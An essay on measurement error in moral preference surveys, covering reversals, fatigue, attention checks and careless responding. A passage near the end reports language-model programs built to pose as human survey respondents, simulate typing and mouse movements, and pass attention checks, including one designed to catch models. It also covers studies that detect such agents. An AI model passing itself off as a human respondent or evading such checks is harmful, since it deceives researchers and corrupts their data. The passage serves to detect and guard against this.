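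The result is strong evidence that lasting changes of mind cannot explain all the reversals, but it does not show that most people went back. In the first interval 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, and in the second 12% did, so odds 4.94 times as high mean that roughly a third of the people who had crossed then crossed back, compared with about 9% of the others. These shares are approximate because the researchers' model adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas. If every answer were an independent draw from a fixed tendency, half of those who had crossed would have crossed back, however strongly each person leaned. The "Neither" option would lower that share somewhat, as would any memory of the second answer. Even so, the figures are still compatible with a minority of the reversals being lasting changes of mind.

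Self-reports also suggest that changes of mind explain only a minority of midpoint crossings. Almost half of the participants had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16% said that they had changed their mind about any of them as a result. These participants accounted for about 19% of the crossings. That figure could overstate the share due to changes of mind, since a person may have rethought one dilemma and reversed on another, or understate it, since people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions. A questionnaire on willingness to revise beliefs did not predict who would reverse. Two other measures of reflective thinking had weak effects in opposite directions.

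With kidney choices, researchers can instead look for changes in the rule behind a person's answers. If the person's weights stay fixed and only the noise varies, models fitted to two sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell slightly as the gap grew, as the previous section described.

Keswani and colleagues then divided their 404 respondents into four groups, according to whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. In the two groups with stable answers, 196 people in all, respondents came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts. The researchers say the choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, simplification was clearest among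 people who seldom reversed their answers, so it is unlikely to explain most reversals.

Another 153 people had both unstable answers and unstable models. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this group significantly changed the weights they gave the features, partly because the study's measure of change rose steeply from session to session. But the measure is a running total of squared differences, so it can only rise, and noisy estimates of fixed weights would make it rise too. For three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one session of this group's answers predicted later answers less well as more questions went by. This is a better sign of drift, though growing carelessness could have the same effect.

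### Whether there is a true preference to err from

The error rate *e* assumes that a person has an underlying preference and that errors are answers that contradict it. Someone who chooses each patient half the time can be given an error rate of 50%, but it would be odd to call half their answers wrong if they never had a view. Some of the interviewees seem to have formed their preferences while answering. Several also wanted more information about the patients. People who make different assumptions about the missing details on different days may choose differently without making a mistake.

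Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object on philosophical grounds to treating both answers as acceptable. If someone judges that an act should be done and later judges that the same act in the same circumstances should not be done, at least one judgement is wrong. This argument is persuasive for their dilemmas, where people could answer "Neither". It is less persuasive for forced choices, because a person who thinks two patients have equal claims must still name one, and can name a different one each time without making incompatible judgements.

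Even when one of two inconsistent answers is a mistake, an observer may be unable to tell which. *On choice inconsistency* makes this argument against policymakers who treat inconsistent choices as errors to correct. It adds that people may regard neither choice as a mistake if the context affected how they valued the outcomes. The objection is weaker when only the left-right position of two patients has changed, since hardly anyone would defend that as a reason to switch.

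Researchers can let people judge their own inconsistencies instead of guessing. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake as a choice that breaks a rule and that the person would not stand by after understanding what the rule implies. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between money lotteries. One rule was to make the same choice every time a pair appeared, and 85% preferred to let it choose for them. Yet 46% of those people broke it when they chose for themselves.

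Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports a similar experiment on hypothetical investments, in which reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with almost all the rules tested.

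The results for repeated choices are less clear than the overall figures suggest. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They compared how often people corrected violations of each rule with how often they corrected violations of its opposite. For repeated pairs, the opposite rule was to switch every time. People treated violations of transitivity as mistakes, but the reanalysis found no evidence that they did the same when they failed to repeat a choice. However, only 5% of the 110 participants had accepted the rule of switching every time, so the comparison for repeated choices rests on about six people at most and could easily have missed a difference.

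The best evidence on moral judgements comes from an experiment reported in *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract. The 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then had a chance to rate them again. In the first round, 62% of the paired ratings were inconsistent. In the second, people reduced the inconsistency in 63% of those pairs and removed it entirely in 46%.

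Some of this improvement would occur by chance, because pairs of ratings that are unusually far apart in one round tend to be closer in the next. But chance cannot easily explain why the average inconsistency across all pairs, including those that were consistent at first, also fell. It fell even among people who rated the cases again on separate screens, and fell further when both cases appeared together. Prompting people to consider whether their first ratings were consistent made no significant further difference.

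People still left 30% of the inconsistent pairs unchanged, sometimes after openly recognising the inconsistency. Others may not have noticed it, since *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* found in two UK experiments that people spot inconsistency more readily in others than in themselves. Some people may also have been forced to choose between options they valued equally, and so had nothing to correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment could not identify such indifference. A kidney survey could test for it by showing respondents two of their own conflicting answers and asking whether one was a mistake, whether they had changed their mind, or whether they had no preference between the patients.

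## Whether answers become less reliable as the survey goes on

Repeating pairs often enough to measure noise makes a survey long, and the length may itself change the noise. Fatigue, a decline in answer quality caused by having already answered many questions, should raise the error rate as the survey goes on. Practice should lower it, because people learn to read the questions and work out what matters to them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about goods and services, where people become more consistent at first and show little sign of fatigue in surveys of up to about 16 questions. A bigger problem is that long moral surveys lose many of their respondents, which doesn't show up in reliability figures.

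### How to tell fatigue from practice

If everyone sees the pairs in the same order, late answers may be inconsistent only because the late pairs happen to be close. Researchers avoid this by giving each respondent a different random order, which spreads the close pairs evenly over the survey.

Researchers can also test for fatigue by repeating pairs, but showing a pair once early and once late is not enough. Suppose a respondent's error rate is 10% at the start and 20% at the end. Two early answers to the same pair disagree 18% of the time, two late answers 32%, and an early and a late answer 26%. A constant error rate of about 15% would also produce 26% disagreement between early and late answers. To detect fatigue, a researcher needs to show the pair twice near the start and twice near the end. This design also separates fatigue from a change of mind, which makes early answers disagree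 with late ones but doesn't make answers within either period less consistent.

A third method uses all the answers, including those to pairs that appear only once. It adds a multiplier α to the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate value for each position *t* in the survey:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = α<sub>*t*</sub> × [*s*(A) − *s*(B)].

Economists call α the scale, and a higher scale means less random error. In the invented kidney example from the previous section, one patient led by 1.8 points and the respondent chose that patient 86% of the time. That figure would fall to 81% if fatigue cut α from 1 to 0.8, or rise to 90% if practice raised α to 1.25 instead. The method assumes that the scores stay the same, so a change in what people care about can look like a change in noise.

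### 155 choices in one sitting

One of the longest experiments of this kind tested economic rather than moral choices. *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (Peterson and Brown, 1998) studied the reliability, transitivity and timing of choices among goods and sums of money. In it, 330 students at Colorado State University chose which of two things they would rather have at no cost. Four of the goods were private, such as a restaurant meal or a $500 flight voucher, and six were public, such as a wildlife refuge or cleaner air and water in the city. Each student compared all ten goods with one another and with 11 sums from $1 to $700, making 155 choices in random order.

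To find inconsistent choices, Peterson and Brown counted how often each option won, ranked the options by their wins, and looked for choices that went against the ranking. In simulations, only about 72% of the choices this method picked out really did go against the simulated person's preferences. It picked out 3,688 of the students' 50,685 choices, or about 11 per student. Peterson and Brown concluded that the data supported transitivity and that each person's order of preference was highly reliable.

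The computer then repeated all of a student's inconsistent choices and ten consistent ones, without announcing the retest. Students switched 61% of the inconsistent choices but only 9% of the consistent ones. If the ten consistent choices were typical, the reversal rate across all pairs was about 13%. That is below the one in five for hard kidney pairs, but many of these pairs were lopsided. Ordinary error could produce a switch rate of about 61% for the inconsistent choices. If 72% of them were mistakes, and students made mistakes a quarter of the time when they saw those pairs again, they would switch 61% of them.

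The economist David Kingsley tested the same data for fatigue in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (2006) and found that the share of inconsistent choices fell as students worked through the 155 questions. For two private goods whose numbers of wins differed by five, the estimates imply that the chance of an inconsistent choice fell from about 7% on the first question to about 4% on the last. Narrowing the gap between two options by one win raised the chance of an inconsistent choice by about as much as 110 questions of practice lowered it.

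Kingsley also estimated how the random error changed. In this model, each good has an average dollar value, and the value a student acts on varies around it with standard deviation

σ(*j*) = λ + β/*j*,

where *j* is the position of the question. A positive β means that noise falls with practice, and a negative β means that fatigue raises it. The estimates of β were positive and statistically significant for both kinds of good.

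| Question | Standard deviation, public goods | Standard deviation, private goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $704 | $508 |
| 10th | $403 | $234 |
| 155th | $372 | $205 |

For two public goods whose average values are $500 apart, the model implies that students choose the less valuable one 31% of the time on the first question, 19% on the tenth and 17% on the last. These figures probably overstate individual students' error rates, because the model assigns everyone the same values and so counts disagreement between students as noise. But the order was random, so disagreement alone should not explain the decline.

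The timing of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Under the formula for σ, nine tenths of the change must occur in the first ten questions, and σ cannot fall and then rise. Kingsley chose this formula because two rougher methods suggested that the noise fell and then levelled off. A large increase near the end is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

Kingsley also reran the analysis using the retest answers wherever students had switched an inconsistent choice, and the trend disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Kingsley's view that students had refined their preferences. Inconsistent choices were more common early in the survey, so correcting them would have removed much of the trend whatever had caused it.

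Two later papers reached the same conclusion. Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments*, attributed the falling error to people getting better at telling the options apart. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, found that people answered faster as they became more consistent. Careless respondents would also speed up, but their answers should become less consistent. Kingsley worked on all three analyses, so they are better treated as one line of evidence than as independent replications.

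People can become more consistent without making better choices, for example by settling on a crude rule. Choices between gambles can test whether people choose better, because some have a right answer. In an example from *Risky decision making*, one gamble pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 otherwise, while another pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 otherwise. For any amount, the first gamble is at least as likely to pay that much or more, yet many undergraduates choose the second. Such mistakes became much less common as the experiment went on, so practice can reduce real errors.

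### Shorter surveys with more to read

Stated choice surveys are closer to the kidney format than comparisons of goods that take only a few words to describe, like a restaurant meal. People in these surveys choose between options that differ on several features, such as the time and cost of a journey. Researchers in this field have long worried about fatigue, largely because of a 1994 experiment by Bradley and Daly. The scale fell significantly as respondents made more choices, up to 16.

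Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the question in *Not bored yet*, using several surveys from different countries, with up to 16 choices per person and the order randomised across respondents. They found no clear downward trend in scale in any of them. The differences in error between questions were often small, and allowing for them made little or no difference to the main results.

They also found that the model's constants generally mattered less as the survey progressed. The constants capture any tendency to choose a particular option, such as the first one listed, regardless of its features. If tired people had stopped reading and clicked the same option each time, the constants should have mattered more.

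Hess and colleagues also reviewed 14 earlier choice experiments, including Bradley and Daly's. Their descriptions fit five patterns.

| How reliability changed | Experiments | Choices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 3 | 8 to 16 |
| Rose, then fell | 4 | Up to 96 |
| Did not change | 3 | 4 to 9 |
| Rose | 3 | 4 to 16 |
| No clear pattern | 1 | 16 |

If both predictions were right, reliability should rise and then fall, with practice having the larger effect at first and fatigue later. In two of the experiments with this pattern, the turning point came after six choices in one and nine in the other, much earlier than anything in the Colorado data. A third experiment compared groups that made different numbers of choices. People who made nine choices had less random error than people who made five, while people who made 17 had slightly more.

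The turning points vary so much that no single number of questions marks the start of fatigue. Some of the variation may come from asking questions in a fixed order, since Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies randomised the order. The amount of reading may matter too, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

Whether people answer online or by post could also matter. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people to make eight choices about high-speed internet service. Those who answered by post were equally consistent throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined. A person with a paper questionnaire can put it down and return to it later, which may explain the difference. But the two groups were separate samples, so the online respondents may have been less committed.

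Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three studies of longer surveys, each with 32 choices between options made up of several features. The researchers asked people how tired they were, inserted trap questions and checked how well a model fitted the answers. They found fatigue but concluded that it had limited consequences for people who run such surveys. However, market researchers mainly want averages over many respondents, and errors that barely affect an average can still create cycles in one person's answers.

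### From flight vouchers to kidneys

Moral choices could be more tiring than choices about flight vouchers. Reading about patients who will die without a transplant may be distressing, and after dozens of pairs people may become numb to the stakes. People may also have more to learn than they would in a voucher survey, because few have ever had to weigh a patient's years of life against time on a waiting list.

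The public goods in the Colorado experiment are a partial guide to moral surveys, since a wildlife refuge or cleaner air benefits other people too. Choices involving these goods were noisier than those involving private goods, but practice reduced the noise by a similar dollar amount. So the benefit of practice is not limited to things people buy for themselves. However, the students never had to decide who would live or compare long lists of features.

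In the ten-session kidney study (Study Two by Boerstler and colleagues), respondents departed from their usual choice in at most 1% of answers on each easy pair. Even if every departure had come in the last two sessions, the rate there would have been only about 5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The respondents who stayed therefore did not lapse into widespread guessing, even after hundreds of questions.

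This limit has two weaknesses. Dropping the sessions with failed attention checks would have removed some of the answers most affected by fatigue, and fatigue could have affected answers to the hard pairs but not the easy ones.

Respondents also had time to recover, because they did only one session a day. At the average pace on repeated pairs, 60 questions take about eight and a half minutes. This is therefore weak evidence about how reliable answers would be in an hour-long sitting.

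Study Two and the larger survey by Keswani and colleagues both showed some pairs twice in every session, so researchers could use these pairs to test directly whether answers become less reliable. Among people who completed both the first and last sessions, they would compare how often the two answers to a repeated pair agreed in the first session with how often they agreed in the last. Recording each pair's position within the session would let them separate tiredness on the day from any effect of repeated sessions.

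People can get through many more moral questions in one sitting when the task is faster. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024), 75 students in the UK made 160 forced choices between short phrases, such as whether it was worse to do something disgusting or to cheat to get ahead. After 14 practice choices, they took about two and a half seconds per answer on average.

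In follow-up studies, the team tested whether people answered differently while doing a second mental task or after drinking a measured amount of alcohol. Neither changed the relationship between people's choices and their scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Fatigue also reduces attention, so this suggests that a tired person's answers would still reflect their broad moral priorities. Tired people might still reverse their choices on individual pairs more often, because those reversals could largely cancel out when the researchers combine 160 answers into five scores.

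Reliability can also be misleading when tired people simplify. Someone who stops reading about dependants and waiting times, and always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain, will rarely reverse a choice. Their answers have become more consistent, but by the definition used here they are fatigued if they still think the other features matter. This may have happened to the steadier respondents in Keswani and colleagues' survey, who came to rely on fewer features. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which features they think should count and compare those with the features they used.

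### The people who stop answering

Dropout may be the most visible sign of fatigue in moral surveys. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study One, 17 of 30 recruits answered all 600 questions. In Study Two, which described patients by more features, only 29 of 82 did.

The larger survey lost even more people, although it asked for half as many answers. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check, 404 (33%) completed at least three sessions, 318 (26%) at least four, and 132 (11%) all five.

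Some of these people may have dropped out because they forgot a session, missed its deadline or found better-paid work, rather than because they were tired of the questions. The studies also recruited from different sources. Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks on Prolific and had approval ratings of at least 98%, which may be why a larger share of their participants stayed. The counts do not separate fatigue from these other reasons.

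If less reliable respondents drop out partway through a survey, the average error rate can fall even though nobody has improved, and this can be mistaken for an effect of practice. Suppose half the respondents have an error rate of 10% throughout and the other half have an error rate of 25%. If everyone in the less reliable half leaves midway, the average falls from 17.5% to 10%. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare early and late answers from the same people. The Colorado result does not have this problem, because the analysis includes 327 of the 330 students and all of them made all 155 choices.

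Comparing only people who finished solves just part of the problem, because those most prone to fatigue may have left. The comparison shows only whether the most persistent respondents became less reliable. In Study Two, average stability on the first hard pair was 86% among the 52 people in the analysis. If the other 30 recruits had stayed and guessed every time, the average for all 82 would have been about 76%. That is close to a worst case, but it shows how much the published figure could depend on who stayed.

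### How long to make a moral survey

A survey of 16 choices carries little risk of fatigue, and one of 32 is probably safe for estimating averages. Students in a laboratory made 155 simple choices and became more consistent. In online surveys with long descriptions, people who don't drop out seem able to handle 60 questions a session, but there is little reason to assume they could handle several hundred.

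Very short surveys also have a disadvantage, because people answer them while still learning the task. Starting with practice pairs that are excluded from the analysis would help. The Colorado estimates suggest that about ten practice pairs would remove most of the early noise, though moral choices may need more.

The early noise also affects the check Clayton and colleagues recommend, which is to repeat the first question at the end. If a person's error rate is 15% on the first question and 10% by the end, the two answers will disagree 22% of the time. A researcher who assumed a constant error rate would estimate it at about 13%, which is too high for most of the survey. Repeating a question that comes after the practice pairs instead would reduce this bias.

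Testing whether one person's moral choices fit a ranking takes far more answers. Seven moral principles make 21 pairs, so 20 answers per pair means 420 answers, or seven sessions of 60. Based on how many recruits in Study Two reached 300 and 600 answers, a researcher would have to recruit about 80 to 140 people to get 50 complete sets. At the completion rate in Keswani and colleagues' survey, getting 50 people through even five sessions would take about 465 attentive participants.

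Asking each pair 10 times instead of 20 would cut the survey to 210 answers, and fewer people would probably drop out, but the results for each person would be less precise. For someone who chooses one option 60% of the time, the standard error of the observed share would rise from about 11 percentage points to about 15, making it harder to tell which option that person prefers.

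## Attention checks and careless answers

Collecting more answers makes a survey more precise only if respondents read the questions. Someone who clicks at random through 60 kidney pairs will reverse about half of their choices when the pairs are repeated, and their data will look like those of someone with no moral preferences. Researchers try to find such people by using attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, and by looking for other signs, such as very fast answers. Careless answering differs from fatigue because it can begin with the first question.

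### What each check can detect

The most direct check is an item that tells respondents which answer to mark. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire in which one item told them to mark "Neutral". The 126 students (11.3%) who marked something else had presumably not read it. But a student who answered at random on the five-point scale had a one in five chance of passing, and one who marked the middle option throughout was certain to pass.

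Careful people can also fail attention checks. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Careless responding detection revisited* that items that tell people which answer to choose, and odd statements such as "I have never used a computer", may confuse careful respondents, and that some people have a legitimate reason for an unusual answer.

Pairwise surveys can disguise an attention check as an ordinary pair in which one option is plainly worse. In two of the 60 pairs in each session, Boerstler and colleagues included a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant, for example a decade. Keswani and colleagues used a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. In both of their check pairs, that patient had also waited less time and would be unable to work. The check therefore finds people who read nothing, but anyone who chose by waiting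 time alone would pass without reading the other seven features.

Repeated pairs are another common check in choice surveys, but they have no right answer. A mismatch may come from carelessness or from another common cause of reversals, such as two options that seem nearly equal.

A long run of identical answers can reveal someone who clicks the same side every time. If the survey randomises which patient appears on the left, a careful respondent's clicks should look like coin tosses. Over 60 questions, a limit of ten in a row on the same side would flag about 5% of careful respondents, while a limit of 15 would flag only about one in 700. No limit of this kind will find someone who alternates between left and right.

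Speed cutoffs remove answers given too quickly for anyone to have read the pair. Goldammer and colleagues report that response times separated careful from careless respondents very well in earlier experiments. The right cutoff depends on the format. In Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues' study, students choosing between short moral phrases took about two and a half seconds per choice on average, so a three-second minimum would delete most of their answers.

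The main time limit in Boerstler and colleagues' study could remove slow answers but not fast ones. The team dropped answers more than three standard deviations from the mean response time. In Study Two, the repeated pairs took 8.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the lower cutoff was a negative time.

A separate analysis tested minimum response times. Average stability in Study Two was 93.1% with all answers included, 93.0% without those under three seconds, and 92.1% without those under nine, so hurried answers do not seem to explain the reversals. The test is slightly biased because people answer easy pairs faster, and a minimum time therefore leaves a larger share of hard ones, but this bias cannot hide a large effect.

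### The chance of passing by luck

Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing a check with two options, so the chance of passing both checks in a session is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The chance of passing both in each of five sessions is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The table compares this person with someone who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest, and with someone who reads everything but fails one check in a hundred by mistake.

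| Respondent | Passes one session | Passes all five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 25% | 0.1% |
| Reads half the pairs | 56% | 6% |
| Reads every pair, with 1% slips | 98% | 90% |

Two checks per session therefore give weak protection against careless answers in a single session but strong protection over five. However, if one failure disqualifies a person from the whole study, the researcher also loses a tenth of the careful respondents over five sessions.

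Boerstler and colleagues discarded only the sessions with a failed check, so a careful person would lose about one session in 50. But someone who clicked randomly through all ten sessions would still get two or three of them into the data, unless another rule removed that person. The 300-answer minimum could have done so. If the 300 answers had to come from valid sessions, only about 8% of such people would have qualified, but Boerstler and colleagues do not report which rule they applied first.

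In the larger survey, failed attention checks reduced the number of participants by 13%, from 1,410 to 1,227. Keswani and colleagues write in the main text that they excluded anyone who failed a check, but in an appendix that they excluded only the sessions with a failed check. Under the stricter rule, someone who clicked at random through three sessions had a 1 in 64 chance of being kept. Under the looser rule, someone who clicked at random through all five sessions had about a 10% chance of getting the three valid sessions that the analysis required.

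These odds make random clicking a poor explanation for a gap in the reversal rates. Keswani and colleagues' respondents departed from their usual choice about 6% of the time even on the most stable pair, compared with at most 1% on the easy pairs in Study Two. Random clickers could produce that gap only if they made up about 14% of the 404 people in the analysis, or 58 people. For that many to pass the looser rule, roughly 560 of the 1,410 recruits would have had to click randomly through all five sessions. The stricter rule would require about 3,700, more than twice the number recruited. Shallow reading remains a possible explanation because the checks were so easy to pass.

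### How common carelessness is and how much it distorts

Ertuna and colleagues report that earlier estimates of careless responding range from 3% to 46% of a sample, most often 8% to 12%. The range is wide partly because researchers define and detect carelessness differently. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is probably junk, depending on the platform, and adds that people who are trying hard also have lapses.

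Asking people to be careful may not help much. Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, ran a randomised experiment with 812 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that showing workers a warning beforehand did not make them less careless.

Simulations that Goldammer and colleagues cite suggest that even 5% or 10% of careless respondents can bias results, including estimates of reliability. For reversal rates, the size of the bias is easy to work out. If a share *c* of respondents click at random and the others reverse at rate *r*, then

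observed reversal rate = (1 − *c*)*r* + *c*/2.

If 10% of respondents click at random, the measured noise rate rises from 20% to 23% on a hard pair and from 1% to about 6% on an easy one. Careless answers therefore matter most when a researcher uses easy pairs to estimate how often people make mistakes.

Careless respondents sometimes follow a habit instead of clicking at random, and some habits can make a survey look more reliable. Suppose 5% of respondents always choose the patient on the left, and the rest reverse their choice 20% of the time when a pair is repeated. If the patients keep their sides, the left-clickers never reverse and the observed reversal rate is 19%. Swapping the sides makes the left-clickers reverse every time, which raises the rate to 24%.

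Rating scales have a similar problem. When Ertuna and colleagues removed the students who had failed the attention check, internal consistency rose, meaning answers to related statements agreed more closely. Most of the gain was in the two parts with reverse-worded statements, where someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves.

A careless-looking respondent may also have real views that the survey fails to record. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science that his team showed pictures of objects such as an eggplant to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of bad data, and 96% gave the Indian English names. Litman concluded that many supposed bots were people abroad who did not speak English well. Excluding them is sensible because their answers do not measure their moral preferences, but those answers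 are not evidence that the preferences are unstable.

### Whom to exclude

Keeping careless people in the data inflates the estimate of human noise. Dropping people for inconsistent answers makes the estimate too low, since inconsistency is what the researcher wants to measure.

*Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* reports an experiment on medication choices in Australia. Of the 161 respondents, 91% passed a test of whether they understood the features as intended, but only 77% gave the same answer to a repeated pair. Clayton and colleagues found the same average match rate in their surveys of political and other choices. Using the repeated pair as an attention check would have excluded nearly a quarter of the sample for an ordinary amount of error.

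Filtering on consistency can make a sample look more reliable in the same way that dropout can. In the mixture from the dropout example, half the sample has an error rate of 10% and half has 25%. If everyone reads every question, the reversal rate for the whole sample is about 28%. If a researcher keeps only the people who match on all six of a set of repeated pairs, 18% of the sample remains, and the reversal rate falls to zero on those six pairs and to 21% on new pairs.

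Lancsar and Louviere, in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, give several reasons why deleting these responses may be inappropriate, and ask in their subtitle whether it amounts to investigating preferences or imposing them. A changed answer to a repeated pair is an especially poor reason for deletion because, as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out, it does not violate random utility theory. Under that theory, a person can choose according to a ranking each time even if the ranking varies from one choice to the next.

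A pair with an obviously worse option is safer, but it also assumes something about respondents' values. Someone who thinks a transplant should go to whoever has waited longest, whatever the medical benefit, could fail a check in which the patient who would die anyway has waited longer. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by giving that patient the shorter wait as well. Researchers can also ask people about apparent failures. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, 2009), respondents thought aloud as they chose, which let researchers see the reasoning behind choices that seemed to break a rule.

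The best answer to the dilemma is to keep the checks separate from the repeated moral pairs, set the exclusion rule before seeing how consistent anyone is, and report results both with and without exclusions. Both kidney studies met the first condition, since none of their check pairs counted towards response stability. But people who fail a check probably also misread more of the real pairs, so excluding them removes some genuine human error along with the random clicking. Comparing the results with and without exclusions would show how much this matters, but neither team reports stability for the people and sessions it removed.

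In the medication study, removing the people who failed the repeated pair left the relative sizes of the estimates unchanged, and the researchers kept everyone in the final model. This result is reassuring for averages, but it is weak evidence about reversal rates, which depend directly on who stays in the sample. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* notes that no standard exists for how many failed tests make a respondent's data unacceptable.

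### Chatbots and automated respondents

According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, online researchers relied for two decades on the rule that "careful, coherent responding is good data". Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that undermines this rule, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The program assigns a language model an age, education, income and home state, stores its earlier answers, and simulates reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attention-check trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and it typed 17 every time.

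Such a program would lower the measured reversal rate, whereas random clicking would raise it. Westwood did not test the program on repeated moral pairs, but a program with a record of its earlier answers could easily repeat them. If 10% of respondents never reversed a choice, a human rate of 20% would appear as 18%. If another 10% clicked at random, it would appear as 21%, so a badly contaminated sample could give nearly the right rate because the two errors offset each other.

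Attention checks could raise the share of automated respondents, because they remove careless humans and leave the programs. Dropout could also raise it. About a third of the attentive participants in the larger kidney survey completed three sessions. If programs made up 5% of the first session and always came back, they would make up about 14% of those who completed three.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a recruitment platform that tracks accounts and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood's experiment shows that a program can pass the checks, but it does not measure how many programs are taking surveys.

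Two studies from 2026 have tried to count AI agents answering online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several automated agents, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. None of the five was a standard attention check. They included measures of typing rhythm, instructions in transparent text that only a program would read, and tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for a person. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific (not significantly higher), 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

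*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower rates of AI agents among 5,200 respondents, with 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. It finds that differences in quality between human respondents are a problem several times larger. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and that outside researchers cannot examine the detection tool.

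The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because the second study mainly tests for automated software, while Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who paste text or look up answers could fail their test. Human cheating may therefore explain much of the gap. The difference between platforms matters for moral surveys because Boerstler and colleagues recruited through Prolific and Keswani and colleagues through Qualtrics. However, their kidney papers appeared in 2024 and 2025, so failure rates from 2026 cannot be applied to them.

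People who consult a chatbot are a separate problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question. Respondents have less reason to use a chatbot for forced choices, since clicking on a patient takes less effort than describing both patients to a chatbot. But forced choices also give researchers less data to inspect. Typing rhythm was the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study, and a survey made up only of clicks records no typing. Asking respondents to explain one of their choices would provide some typing data, but it might encourage a few of them to open a chatbot.

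Contamination can also change the moral views a survey reports. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, while those who had passed gave 1.04. Humans who cheat with AI would presumably also approve of it, so the difference need not come from the programs alone. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that AI output varies far less than human output. Automated respondents would therefore tend to make people appear to agree more than they do. A researcher who used such a sample to judge a language model would partly be comparing it with other language models.

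For now, the cost of running an agent gives surveys some protection. An agent designed with full knowledge of Zhang and colleagues' tests passed every test it attempted, but each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. That gap may not last, and it is smaller for long moral surveys. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour, or about $4.40 for a typical session.

The safest human baselines come from people researchers watch as they answer, or from data collected before automated respondents existed. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma study, published in 2022, people reversed their answers about as often as on the hard kidney pairs. Automated respondents are therefore unlikely to account for much of the inconsistency measured so far.

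## How many preference cycles noise alone produces

A person with a perfectly consistent ranking will still produce preference cycles if some choices are mistakes. When every choice has the same chance of going against the ranking, the expected share of cyclic triads is half the reversal rate. A reversal rate of one in five, typical of close moral choices, would produce cycles in about 10% of triads. The real share should usually be lower, because the mistakes that cause most cycles involve options far apart in the ranking, and people seldom confuse those.

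### Three choices with the same error rate

Suppose a respondent thinks A is the worst of three wrongs and C the least bad. Each of the three choices goes against this ranking with probability *e*, independently of the others. The table lists every possible outcome.

| Pairs with a mistake | What the answers show | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | (1 − *e*)³ |
| A and B | B, A, C | *e*(1 − *e*)² |
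| B and C | A, C, B | *e*(1 − *e*)² |
| A and C | A cycle | *e*(1 − *e*)² |
| A and B, B and C | A cycle | *e*²(1 − *e*) |
| A and B, A and C | B, C, A | *e*²(1 − *e*) |
| B and C, A and C | C, A, B | *e*²(1 − *e*) |
| All three | C, B, A | *e*³ |

Adding the two rows that give a cycle produces

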